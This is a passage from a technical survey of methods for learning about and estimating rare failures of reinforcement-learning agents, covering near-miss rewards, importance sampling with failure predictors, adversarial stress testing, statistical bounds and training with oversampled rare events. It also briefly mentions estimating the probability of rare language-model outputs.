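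The researchers attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned from old data as it trains on new data. When an agent avoids a danger, the danger disappears from its recent episodes, and training on those episodes can make it forget how to avoid the danger. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, reported the same cycle even on toy problems, where agents periodically returned to catastrophic states they had learned to avoid. In both cases the agents had already seen the failures, so seeing a failure once may not be enough. However, these were small agents trained with older algorithms, and storing past failures for replay would solve part of the problem.

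### Learning from near-misses

Real environments often give signs of danger other than crashes. Suppose that in the invented example, the risky action brings the agent within a metre of another car once in 100 episodes, and that one in 1,000 of these close approaches ends in a crash. The crash rate is still one in 100,000 episodes. The designer could replace the penalty of 10,000 for a crash with a penalty of 10 for every close approach. The average loss from the risk would stay at 0.09, but the standard deviation of the return would fall from 32 to about 1. The learner would then need around 500 risky episodes instead of 490,000, and most likely none of them would contain a crash.

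The improvement depends on the designer knowing that near-misses lead to crashes, and roughly how often. If only one near-miss in 100,000 led to a crash, the penalty would make the agent far too cautious. The penalty would also do nothing about crashes that can happen without a near-miss first, such as driving into a white trailer that the vision system mistakes for sky.

Liu and Feng argue in their preprint that critical events should include both crashes and episodes in which the car got into a dangerous situation and escaped. The learner needs both because crashes supply the penalties and escapes supply the rewards for handling the situation well.

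A reward that varies continuously with the danger has much the same effect as a near-miss penalty. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid earned a reward at every step in proportion to the height of its head, so a stumble lowered its reward even when it did not fall. It also trained with random noise added to its actions, which made it stumble more, and with 1,000 recorded episodes from another trained agent. The recorded episodes alone cut its failure rate roughly fourfold. An agent with the humanoid's final failure rate would fail only two or three times over the full number of training episodes, which is hardly enough to learn from. The humanoid must therefore have learned most of what it did about falling from stumbles, or from falls by earlier and noisier versions of itself.

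The intrinsic fear method of Lipton and colleagues trains a second network to estimate the probability that a catastrophe is imminent, so a designer does not have to list the warning signs. The algorithm subtracts a penalty based on that estimate from the value it is learning. One recorded catastrophe can then teach the agent to avoid many of the states that led up to it. In their experiments, the method solved small problems that the ordinary algorithm could not, and it improved scores on several Atari games. But the second network needs examples of catastrophes before it can predict them.

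### When temporal-difference learning does better

Temporal-difference learning updates the value of a state using the estimated value of the next one, so it can exploit intermediate states without any special reward. In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) studied how much this helps in estimating the probability of a rare event. Direct averaging needs a number of episodes inversely proportional to that probability.

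Estimating the probability of a rare failure in stages can take far fewer samples than estimating it directly. Suppose that a crash requires five steps in a row towards danger, each with probability 0.1, and that the episode ends safely if any step goes otherwise. The crash probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Estimating it directly to within about 10% takes some 10 million episodes. A tester who can start the agent at each of the five stages can instead estimate each 0.1 separately and multiply the results. About 4,500 observations at each stage, or 22,500 in all, give the same precision, because each step is common enough to observe often.

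Cheng and Weare analysed a version of the method called least-squares temporal-difference learning. It estimates the probability of every transition from the data and then solves the equations that link the values of all the states. In their main example, the states form a line, and the agent tends to get stuck near the middle and the two ends. The relative error of direct averaging grew exponentially with the number of states n, while the squared relative error of the least-squares method grew more slowly than n³. Standard theory for systems of equations predicts much larger errors because it allows for the worst possible errors in the estimated transitions. Sampling does not produce such errors, since the error in a transition's estimated probability shrinks with the probability.

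The general proof requires that every state appear as a starting point with probability at least c/n, for some constant c. It also requires that steps of moderate probability connect all the states, and that long jumps be very unlikely. The rare event must therefore build up gradually, through steps that are common once the agent has reached the right state.

The condition on starting points matters a lot for ordinary training. Suppose every episode in the five-stage chain starts at the first stage. Of the episodes that reach a given stage, the fraction that pass it is the number that reach the next stage divided by the number that reach this one. When the tester multiplies the five fractions, everything cancels except the number of crashes divided by the number of episodes. This is the direct estimate, so the advantage disappears. Some of it may remain in more complicated environments, where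 different paths pass through the same states.

When Cheng and Weare drew starting states in their own example at the states' natural frequency instead of evenly, the error of the least-squares method also grew exponentially. With 80 states and about 5 million sampled transitions, the method usually gave no answer. By their formula, the rarest state comes up as a starting point only about once in 3.4 million draws, so the data often lacked something the equations needed. They expected somewhat different results from a single long run cut into pieces, where the samples are not independent.

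So the method avoids the problem of rare events mainly when someone has already made the dangerous states common. A simulator that can start an episode in any state does this, and noisy exploration or data from less skilled versions of the agent do it to a lesser degree. All of these differ from sampling the finished agent and letting failures occur at their natural frequency, the approach Uesato and colleagues had criticised.

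The theorem also does not directly cover training, because it assumes a fixed policy and a finite number of states. A humanoid's policy changes after every update, and its joint angles vary continuously. Most deep reinforcement learning uses an online form of temporal-difference learning that adjusts its estimates in small steps, and Cheng and Weare note that this converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur. The humanoid agent used a learned value estimate of this general kind, and its reliability still rose and fell.

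### What remains of the lower bound

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues went beyond their lemma and argued that if an accident has probability p, a learner must sample 1/p episodes on average before it sees one. They said this "immediately implies" that any algorithm maximising expected return needs at least 1/p episodes. The average is correct if the episodes come from a policy with that accident rate, but the conclusion about all algorithms does not follow, because the learner may have seen accidents when its policy was worse, or learned from near-misses without seeing an accident.

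The bound does hold when the accident itself is the only sign that an action is dangerous. Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best arm identification in rare events*, studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options to find the one with the highest average reward. Each option nearly always gives no reward and very occasionally gives a large one, as when an online advertisement leads to a sale. There are no intermediate states, and so no warnings. For a fixed chance of error, the number of trials any method needs grows in proportion to one over the probability of the rarest reward. With two options, the result applies equally to rare losses, because finding the better option also identifies the worse one.

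Their formula also shows how many fewer episodes a learner would need if it analysed its data as well as possible. If the learner already knows the return from the safe action and the penalty for a crash, it has to distinguish the risky action's crash rate of one in 100,000 from the break-even rate of one in a million. Being right 95% of the time takes at least 150,000 risky episodes on average. That is about a third of the number needed when comparing averages, but far more than the 500 that were enough with near-misses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' faster algorithm reduces only computing time. In their experiments, it ran 6 to 12 times faster than an existing method but needed 1–13% more trials.

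The number of episodes a learner needs therefore depends less on how rare the failure is than on how rare its first recognisable warning is. Agents probably learn first to avoid the failures that come with plenty of warning, because those are the ones they can learn from. The failures left in a well-trained agent are then more likely to be ones that come without warning, for which the 1/p bound still applies.

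## Finding rare failures and estimating their probability

A tester with a simulator can run extra episodes from situations where the agent is likely to fail, then correct the results for having oversampled those situations. This can take far fewer episodes than waiting for failures to occur at their natural frequency, but the tester needs some idea of which situations lead to failure.

### Importance sampling

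Statisticians call this approach importance sampling. Suppose an initial condition x has natural probability P(x), and the tester draws it with a different probability, Q(x). Q is called the proposal distribution. Each episode then receives a weight of

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

If the tester draws a certain start 50 times as often as it would naturally arise, an episode from that start has a weight of 1/50. After n episodes, with c = 1 for each failure and c = 0 for every other episode, the estimated failure probability is

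p̂ = [w(x₁)c₁ + … + w(xₙ)cₙ] / n

On average across repeated tests, p̂ equals p, because the weights cancel the change in how often each start is selected. This holds for any proposal that has a nonzero chance of selecting each start from which the agent can fail. The choice of proposal affects only how much the estimate varies between tests, but that variation can be very large.

As an invented example, suppose that 99% of an agent's starts are easy and that it fails from them once in a million episodes. The other 1% are hard, and it fails from them once in 100. Its failure probability is then

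p = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

or about one in 9,900. Ordinary sampling would produce about one failure in 10,000 episodes. If the tester draws easy and hard starts equally often, 10,000 episodes contain about 50 failures, nearly all from hard starts, and each of those counts as 0.02 of a failure. The expected total is still about one, but an average based on 50 failures is much steadier than one based on a single failure.

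### How strongly to favour the hard starts

The agent fails from start x with probability f(x). In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues proved that when outcomes are partly random, the best proposal weights each start by the square root of f(x) rather than by f(x).

The variance of one weighted outcome, wc, is the average of (wc)² minus p². Since p is fixed, only the first term can be reduced. The outcome c is 0 or 1, so c² equals c, and its average for a given start is f(x). The tester therefore wants to minimise the average of w²f, which is the average of (w√f)², over starts drawn from Q. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, and the two are equal only when the quantity is constant. The average of w√f under Q is also the same for every proposal, because it equals the average of √f at natural frequency. So the variance is lowest when w√f is the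 same for every start, which means that

Q(x) ∝ P(x) √f(x)

In the invented example, this gives easy starts a share proportional to 0.99 × 0.001 and hard starts a share proportional to 0.01 × 0.1. These are almost equal, so the equal split was close to the best possible. The equal split reduces the variance by a factor of 25.6, so estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 39,000 episodes instead of 990,000.

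Drawing starts in proportion to f itself would not reduce the variance. About 99% of the episodes would begin from hard starts, and a failure from an easy start would count as 101 failures. Such failures would almost never happen, but each would change the estimate so much that the overall variance would be the same as under ordinary sampling.

If the start alone decided the outcome, f would always be 0 or 1 and would equal its own square root. The best proposal would then draw only starts that lead to failure, and every episode would give an estimate of exactly p. No tester can do this, because calculating the weights requires knowing p. When chance also affects the outcome, the estimate has some variance even if f is known perfectly.

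### A predictor trained on weaker agents

Testers do not know f, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network, called the failure probability predictor, to estimate it. Collecting enough of the humanoid's rare failures from the finished agent to train this predictor would have taken far more episodes than were used to train the agent.

The researchers trained the failure predictor on records of the agent's own training, when earlier versions of it had failed more often. For each episode, the predictor received the initial condition, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. It learned to predict from these whether the episode would end in failure. The researchers left out the beginning of training, when failures were very common, and used the last 150,000 episodes for the driving agent and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. Training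 had already produced this data, so they did not need to run extra episodes to collect it.

This works if weak and strong agents tend to fail from the same starts. Uesato and colleagues described an idealised case in which the probability of failure is the difficulty of the start multiplied by the weakness of the agent. In that case, a weak agent that fails 100 times as often as the finished one reveals the difficulty of starts 100 times as fast. The predictor may still be badly wrong about how often the finished agent fails overall, but multiplying all its estimates by the same factor changes neither the ranking of starts nor the proposal distribution. If the finished agent fails in ways that earlier agents never did, their records do not help.

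The humanoid failed so rarely that its failure predictor used a design suited to learning from few examples. It found the 32 most similar starting poses in the training data and averaged their outcomes, giving closer matches more weight. If no pose was similar, the estimated probability of failure moved towards one half. The predictor therefore rated unfamiliar poses as dangerous, and the tester was likely to try them.

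### Searching for a failure

The simplest use of the predictor is to find a single failure, which a developer can study or use in further training. In the driving task, the starting condition was the shape of the track, and the agent failed if it hit a wall. In the humanoid task, the starting condition was a standing pose, and the agent failed if it fell and its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The search sampled 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from their natural distribution, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

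The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, over five separately trained agents for each task.

| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Repeating starts that led to failure in training | No better than ordinary sampling | 10,000 |
| Failure probability predictor | 5 | 33 |

Even for the agents on which the predictor helped least, it was 65 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in driving and 2,100 times as efficient in the humanoid task. The overall speedup was smaller because the predictor took time to train. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours by ordinary sampling. With the predictor, it took 70 minutes of training and 6 minutes of searching, which is about 61 times faster. In driving, the overall speedup was 27-fold.

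A simpler method is to repeat the starts that caused failures in training, and this was often useful for the humanoid. But an agent can learn to handle those starts and still fail from others. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old starts produced a failure. In driving, the agents had trained on harder tracks than the test used, so fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that could occur in the test, and repeating those produced no new failures.

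The search's speed depends somewhat on the number of candidates. With a tenth as many, it took four or five times as many episodes to find a failure, and with ten times as many, it was about twice as fast. In both cases, it found failures far sooner than ordinary sampling did.

### Estimating how often an agent fails

A search that always picks the most dangerous start cannot measure p, because it ignores the other starts from which the agent might fail. To estimate p, the researchers drew starts at their natural frequency, accepted each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and ran the agent only from accepted starts. This is a simple way to sample from the square-root proposal. Calculating the weights also requires the average of that square root over all natural starts, which takes very little compute because only the predictor has to run.

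The driving task needed 750 episodes with the predictor, and 11,000 with ordinary sampling, for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of three of p. The humanoid needed 15,000 with the predictor instead of the 510,000 mentioned earlier, a 34-fold reduction. This is much smaller than the 3,100-fold reduction in the search for failures because a search can concentrate on the worst starts, while an estimate needs episodes from every kind of start that contributes much to p.

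The 34-fold reduction still makes some previously impractical tests feasible, because 15,000 episodes is only about a twentieth of the number used to train the humanoid.

The researchers also used the same estimates to choose among the 50 versions of the humanoid described earlier. By the end of the evaluation, ordinary sampling had found no failures in 36 of them, so it left only a random choice among those 36. Using the predictor, they soon found failures in the weak versions and could select a version more than three times as reliable as the one ordinary sampling was expected to yield.

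### Methods that need a measure of danger

Methods for estimating the probability of rare failures existed long before anyone applied them to reinforcement learning. Most rely on a graded score of how close an episode came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two cars.

The cross-entropy method uses such a score to improve the proposal in stages, as *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes. The tester runs a batch of episodes, ranks them by score, and temporarily treats the most dangerous fraction, perhaps a tenth, as failures, even if nothing went wrong in them. The tester then adjusts the proposal to make such episodes more common, taking the weights into account, and runs another batch. The score threshold for counting an episode as a failure rises from batch to batch until it matches the real definition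 of failure.

Splitting and a related method, subset simulation, also work in stages. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains that subset simulation replaces one rare event with a series of nested events, each fairly common once the previous one has occurred. The tester multiplies the probabilities of the stages, as in the five-stage chain described earlier. This requires a way to produce more episodes that have already reached a given stage, such as saving the simulator's state and continuing from it several times.

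Uesato and colleagues did not compare their predictor with either method, arguing that neither would work well when the only signal is whether the agent failed. If every episode in a batch scores zero, the tester cannot tell which were more dangerous, so the first stage cannot begin. But the humanoid's head height also shows how close it is to falling. A comparison using head height as the score would have been informative, although a good score is harder to think of for many other failures.

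### Controlling what happens during an episode

The predictor of Uesato and colleagues uses only the initial conditions of an episode. But many failures depend on later events, such as a series of gusts or a sudden move by another driver. Several methods therefore train a second agent, the adversary, to choose these disturbances at every step.

Adaptive stress testing trains the adversary to find likely failures. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes the usual reward. At each step, the adversary receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so less probable disturbances lower its reward more. If the episode ends without a failure, the adversary also receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance to failure reached during the episode. Together, these terms train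 it to cause failures using the most probable disturbances it can find.

These failures can be useful to engineers, but they do not show what p is. The probability density of a single sequence of gusts can be tiny even for a common kind of failure, because countless slightly different sequences would have the same result. Lipkis and Agogino warn that people can easily mistake these tiny densities for evidence of very low risk. The adversary also tends to keep finding minor variations of the same failure.

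The researchers proposed centring a proposal distribution on the adversary's disturbances and then applying importance sampling. In their test, an aircraft approached a runway in gusty wind, with a known failure probability of about 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Ordinary sampling would need, on average, more than a trillion episodes to find one failure. After 25,000 training episodes and 10 million test episodes, their method estimated 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low. The problem was deliberately simple, since the aircraft did not correct its course. They expect the method to do worse on longer episodes.

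Long episodes are a problem because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the adversary makes each of 20 disturbances twice as likely as normal, the episode's weight is about one in a million. Small differences in step weights between episodes also multiply, so a few large weights can dominate the estimate when episodes are long.

Corso and colleagues trained the adversary to sample failures in proportion to their likelihood, rather than to find only the most likely one. They tested this on a controller that balanced a pendulum under random forces and failed about twice in 100,000 episodes. With 50,000 episodes, ordinary sampling had an average error of about 100%, while the best versions of their method had errors of 10% and 11%. However, the "true" values came from 5 million ordinary episodes, which would contain only about 100 to 130 failures, so those values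 are themselves uncertain by around 10%. The method also failed in early trials where the adversary had to control many disturbances at once.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combined an adversary with temporal-difference learning. In the hardest test, a car turned left across the path of another car and crashed with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. With this method, the estimate converged after about 1,000 episodes, whereas ordinary sampling would need 1.76 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. To find the first crashes, Xu and colleagues initially gave the adversary a wider range of behaviour.

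The estimates were 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ too high on average, and their standard deviation over five runs was 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is larger than p. A single run might therefore give the right order of magnitude but could not be relied on for much more. Ordinary sampling had a lower root-mean-square error, even though it found no crashes and always returned zero. Root-mean-square error measures absolute error, so it is a poor way to compare the methods when p is tiny.

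Liu and Feng's way of training simulated vehicles to provoke crashes, described earlier, also depends on control over the surrounding traffic.

### A commercial truck and a language model

Most of these experiments used small problems or simple driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In a simulated motorway scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A standard academic driving model crashed in 40% of episodes, but the commercial planner did not crash in any of its 2,000 episodes, which took 26 hours to run.

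The researchers then tried adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. Diffusion-based sampling trains a generative model, of the kind that produces images, on sequences of position errors. It keeps the 30% of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on them and repeats. The researchers trained each method for 1,000 episodes and then tested it for 300. The truck crashed in 95% of the test episodes under adaptive stress testing and in 3% under diffusion-based sampling.

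Adaptive stress testing had a higher crash rate than diffusion-based sampling, but that does not make it the better method, because its crashes mostly followed one pattern and involved much less likely position errors. Diffusion-based sampling produced more varied and more plausible crashes. Of its nine crashes, the researchers classed five as planner failures and four as unavoidable, because the truck could not physically have braked hard enough.

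Neither method produced an estimate of p, and any estimate would depend on the assumed position errors. Warner and colleagues assumed that these errors followed a bell-shaped distribution that widened with distance, rather than measuring them on a real truck. They intended the distribution as an upper limit on how inaccurate an acceptable sensor could be. Under that assumption, by the rule of three, the 2,000 episodes without a crash show only that p is below about one in 670.

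A language model chooses each word partly by chance, so much of the randomness comes from the model itself. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted the parameters of a copy of the model to make a chosen rare output more common, and used that copy as the proposal. In their most easily checked tests, for outputs with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to alter the copy. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of them fell within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability on average.

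The methods differ in what the tester must be able to control and what the tester needs to measure.

| Method | What the tester controls | What guides it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability predictor | Initial conditions | Failures of weaker agents | Failures and an estimate of p |
| Cross-entropy method | Initial conditions or disturbances with known probabilities | Graded danger score | Estimate of p |
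| Splitting and subset simulation | Continuation from intermediate stages | Graded danger score | Estimate of p |
| Adaptive stress testing | Disturbances at each step | Their probability and the distance to failure | Likely failures |
| Corso and colleagues | Disturbances at each step | Their probability and a graded danger score | Estimate of p |
| Xu and colleagues | Other vehicles or disturbances at each step | Failures found with a wide initial range of behaviour | Estimate of p |
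| Diffusion-based failure sampling | Disturbances at each step | Distance to failure | Varied failures |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's own parameters | A smooth substitute for the event | Estimate of p |

### Failures the predictor misses

All the methods that estimate p share a weakness. An estimate can be correct on average and still be too low in most tests.

Suppose that in the earlier example, one in 1,000 of the starts that the predictor rates as easy is a trap from which the agent fails one time in ten. These traps add as much risk as the hard starts do, so the true value of p is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the tester still runs 5,000 episodes, drawing easy and hard starts equally often, about 25 will fail from hard starts, but there is a 78% chance that none will fail from a trap.

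In that case, the tester's estimate will be about 1 × 10⁻⁴, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of only 20%. In the other 22% of tests, each trap failure adds 4 × 10⁻⁴, which makes the estimate far too high. The estimates are correct on average, but the tester runs only one test. Ordinary sampling would also do badly with 5,000 episodes, since it would find no failures 37% of the time. But a tester who saw no failures would at least know that the test had revealed little.

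Corso and colleagues found the same effect in experiments with a pendulum that could fall to the left or to the right. In the version where the forces could take any value, a single adversary usually learned to cause only one kind of fall, and its estimates were 51% too low on average, with a spread of 2 percentage points. Repeating the test would not have exposed the error, because nearly every run produced a similar underestimate. With two adversaries, each could specialise in one direction, and the average error fell to 4%.

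The cross-entropy method has given even more misleading results. In an easier version of the left-turn test, Xu and colleagues found that it caused more crashes than their own method but estimated a crash probability of practically zero, when the true value was 6.3%. A high crash rate in testing is therefore poor evidence that the estimate is accurate. They suspected that the cross-entropy method had concentrated on only some of the ways to crash. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) also reports that estimates become less stable when failures fall into several separate groups.

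Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that their predictor could miss failures, but gave reasons to expect fewer misses. Because it learns from weaker agents, it usually overestimates risk, and the humanoid version assigns high risk to unfamiliar starting conditions. They also recommended running ordinary sampling alongside the predictor and using the sampling estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of episodes. Their best evidence was that the predictor's estimates agreed with reference values from millions of ordinary episodes. This is good evidence for the two tasks they tested, but a developer who could run that many episodes would have little need for the predictor.

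### From an estimate to a guarantee

An estimate can look precise and still be far too low, so it is not a guarantee. Uesato and colleagues wrote that adversarial testing approaches "make weak assumptions, but also do not provide guarantees". They saw such testing as a way to check the assumptions behind methods that do provide guarantees.

It is possible to derive a valid upper bound on p from importance sampling. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, did so by drawing only a fraction α of starts from the region where they suspected failures. The rest they drew at natural frequency. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), so a single unexpected failure has a limited effect on the estimate. With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most

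p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)(1 − α)]

where V is the variance of the weighted outcomes in the test. In one of their experiments, a simulated drone broke its height limits in about 1.37% of episodes. After a million episodes, with 15% of starts drawn from the suspected region, their bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from a standard test that used ordinary sampling.

That improvement came in a case where failures were common. If no episode fails, the first two terms are zero, but the third is still about 10/n at 95% confidence with α = 0.15. Showing that p is below ε therefore takes about 10/ε episodes, compared with only 3/ε using the rule of three.

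A better formula could reduce the 10 to about 3.5 at best. All the failures might lie outside the suspected region, and the tester draws starts from outside it only 0.85 times as often as they naturally arise. Ruling this out takes 3/(0.85ε), or about 3.5/ε, episodes, which is more than the 3/ε needed with no predictor. Importance sampling can therefore greatly reduce the number of episodes needed to measure failures of a kind the tester already suspects, but not the number needed to rule out others.

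To get a guarantee from fewer episodes, the tester has to assume something about the predictor. For example, if the predictor never understated the risk of any start by more than a factor of ten, then ten times its average prediction over natural starts would be an upper bound on p, and the tester would not need to run the agent at all. But records of weaker agents cannot justify that assumption for kinds of failure those agents never had.

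## Training on deliberately frequent failures

A simulator that can make failures more common is useful for training as well as testing. In the earlier example, the risky action returned 1.01 but led once in 100,000 episodes to a crash with a penalty of 10,000. A learner needed about 490,000 risky episodes to see that the action was a bad choice. Suppose the simulator lets the learner raise the crash rate to 9%. Importance sampling then gives each crash a weight of about 1/9,000 and every other episode a weight of about 1.1. The weighted average is still 0.91, the true expected return of the risky action, but the standard deviation falls from 32 to 0.64. The learner then needs only about 200 episodes, including about 18 crashes.

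Without the weights, the learner would be training for a world in which 9% of risky actions really do end in a crash.

### Raising the rate of rare events

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, applied this idea to temporal-difference learning. In their model, the environment usually follows its normal dynamics but occasionally switches to others:

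P(s′ | s, a) = (1 − η) N(s′ | s, a) + η D(s′ | s)

N gives the probability of each next state s′ under normal conditions, and depends on the agent's action a. D gives the probabilities when a rare event occurs, such as a gust of wind or a failed network link, and does not depend on the action. The rare event has a small natural probability η at each step. The method does not require N or D to be known, but it does require the value of η and a simulator in which η can be replaced with a higher rate, η′.

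After each step the learner calculates a weight w, which is η/η′ if the rare event occurred and (1 − η)/(1 − η′) if it did not. It then updates its estimate of the state's value:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate. The only change from ordinary temporal-difference learning is that w multiplies the target, r + γV(s′). The weighted target has the same average at the raised rate as the ordinary target has at the natural rate, so both methods converge to the same values. (The full algorithm also passes each correction back to states visited earlier.)

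The algorithm finds a good value for η′ as it runs. It starts at one half and keeps two running estimates for each state: T, the contribution of rare events to the state's value, and U, the contribution of ordinary steps. It then sets

η′ = |T| / (|T| + |U|)

within limits that keep η′ away from 0 and 1. If rare events account for a quarter of a state's value, they should occur in a quarter of the simulated steps from that state. When T and U have the same sign, this rate makes the average weighted target equal after both kinds of step, so it no longer matters for the noise which kind occurs. A penalty gives them opposite signs, and some noise remains. The 9% in the example above comes from this formula.

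### Tests on fixed policies

Frank and colleagues first tried the algorithm on small random environments with ten ordinary states and one rare-event state, which the agent entered with probability 0.001 at each step. The reward was about 1 for an ordinary step and about 10,000 for a rare event. They made the rare event's reward positive because one of the algorithms used for comparison could not handle negative rewards. By a rough calculation, rare events contributed about 27% of a state's value, so the formula would make them about 270 times as common as they naturally were.

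In this comparison, ordinary temporal-difference learning received 2,300 steps for every step the new algorithm took, enough for a 90% chance of seeing at least one rare event. Over the whole test, it received 11.5 million real steps, while the new algorithm took 5,000. The new algorithm still had a lower average error over 70 runs. It also did almost as well as an older method that has to know and control every transition probability in the environment.

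The second test was a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. The penalty for undelivered traffic was far larger than the reward for delivered traffic, and the nine links formed a tree, so the failure of any link cut the network in two. Frank and colleagues give the natural probability of at least one link failing on a given day as 0.00896, although their stated rate of one failure per link every 1,460 days would give only about 0.0061. The algorithm raised this probability to 0.155, as if each link failed once every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the ordinary estimate was noisy and reached the same value only in longer runs.

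Each episode in this test lasted ten simulated years, so even at the natural failure rate it contained 20 to 30 days with a failure. The result therefore shows that the algorithm learns faster from failures that ordinary sampling would also have included.

Neither test involved improving a policy. In the network test, the algorithm estimated the value of one fixed rule, which was to build the tree and add capacity to any link that reached 90% use. It did not look for a network that could survive a broken link, although better estimates would help a learner look for one.

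The other main limitation is that the method requires a rare event that does not depend on the agent's actions. Gusts and broken cables meet this requirement, but the crash in the invented example does not, because it happens only if the agent takes the risky action. A designer can sometimes avoid this problem by raising the rate of a trigger, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and letting the agent's policy determine whether a crash follows.

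Another option is to collect data with a behaviour policy, which takes the dangerous action more often than the agent does, and to weight the results. Suppose the agent now takes the risky action in only one episode in 100. By the same reasoning as the square-root rule for choosing starts, the best behaviour policy takes the risk in about 24% of episodes. This reduces the variance of the estimated return about 14-fold. Even then, crashes occur only once in 413,000 episodes, because the behaviour policy changes the agent's choices, not how the environment responds to them.

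### Improving the policy at the same time

In *OFFER*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) trained a policy and a proposal distribution together. During training, the proposal distribution controlled simulator settings, such as wind speed, that nobody could control in use. The goal was still to maximize expected return in the natural environment.

The algorithm, whose name is short for off-environment reinforcement learning, runs one episode τ under the current proposal Q and calculates a weighted policy gradient:

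ĝ = [P(τ) / Q(τ)] × Σₜ γᵗ uₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

P(τ)/Q(τ) is the importance weight, and uₜ estimates how much better the action at step t turned out than a baseline. The algorithm then makes two updates, one to the policy's parameters θ and one to the proposal's parameters ψ. In simplified form, they are

θ ← θ + α H⁻¹ ĝ

ψ ← ψ + β |ĝ|² ∇ log Q(τ)

The first update is an ordinary policy-gradient step, except that H rescales it separately for each parameter, using an estimate of how sharply the objective curves. Without this, a learning rate suited to ordinary returns would be far too large for parameters that matter only in a crash. The second update reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. It makes an episode more likely in proportion to the squared size of its weighted gradient, so the proposal moves towards the episodes that currently add the most variance. As those episodes become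 more common, their weights shrink and the update favours them less strongly.

Ciosek and Whiteson tested this on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, they shifted the landscape, which changed when the car should reverse, and multiplied the penalties by 1,000. An ordinary policy-gradient method learned to drive well in the normal episodes, but its average penalty hardly improved because almost all of it came from the rare ones. Their algorithm raised the share of rare episodes to about 80% when the agent could tell the two kinds apart, and to about 90% when it could not. Frank and colleagues' formula would give a similar figure if the agent drove equally well in both kinds, because about 91% of the expected penalty would then come from the rare episodes.

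The researchers proved that the policy converges to a local optimum under certain conditions, including that it stays in a region where the objective has a convenient shape. A poor proposal only slows convergence, but the delay could be large. The second update learns from the same episodes as the first, so it gets no signal to favour a rare event that has not yet happened. At a natural rate of 1%, the first such event takes about 100 episodes to appear. At one in a million, it would take about a million, unless the designer began with a proposal that already made unusual conditions common.

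### Large weights

Oversampling failures also makes ordinary behaviour rare. If the network's failure rate is 0.155 a day and an episode lasts 30 days, only about one in 156 simulated episodes has no failures, whereas 76% of real 30-day periods would have none. Each failure-free episode therefore gets a weight of about 120, and a few of them can dominate the estimate. The daily weights multiply, so the problem gets worse with longer episodes, as it does in testing.

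The simplest version of the mountain-car test avoided this because a single draw determined whether the whole episode was rare. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) warned that Ciosek and Whiteson's estimates become unstable if the settings affect more than the initial state. Temporal-difference learning can avoid long products of weights by using only the latest step's weight, but it then relies more heavily on its own estimates of future reward.

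### A model in place of weights

Paul and colleagues proposed a method without importance weights. If R(π, x) is the return of policy π under environment setting x, they want the policy that maximises

J(π) = Σₓ P(x) R(π, x)

which is again the expected return at natural frequency. They fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that assumes similar inputs give similar outputs, and it attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Its inputs are the policy and the setting together, so it can predict how a policy would do under settings in which nobody has tried it.

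From these predictions, the algorithm calculates a mean μ(π) and an uncertainty σ(π) for each policy's expected return. Each round begins with two choices:

π ← the policy with the highest μ(π) + κσ(π)

x ← the setting that would most reduce the uncertainty about J(π)

The constant κ determines how much the algorithm favours policies whose performance is still uncertain. The algorithm simulates the chosen pair and updates the model, then runs a second simulation to recheck the policy that currently looks best. It uses the natural probabilities P(x) only to average the model's predictions, so no single simulation can receive an enormous weight.

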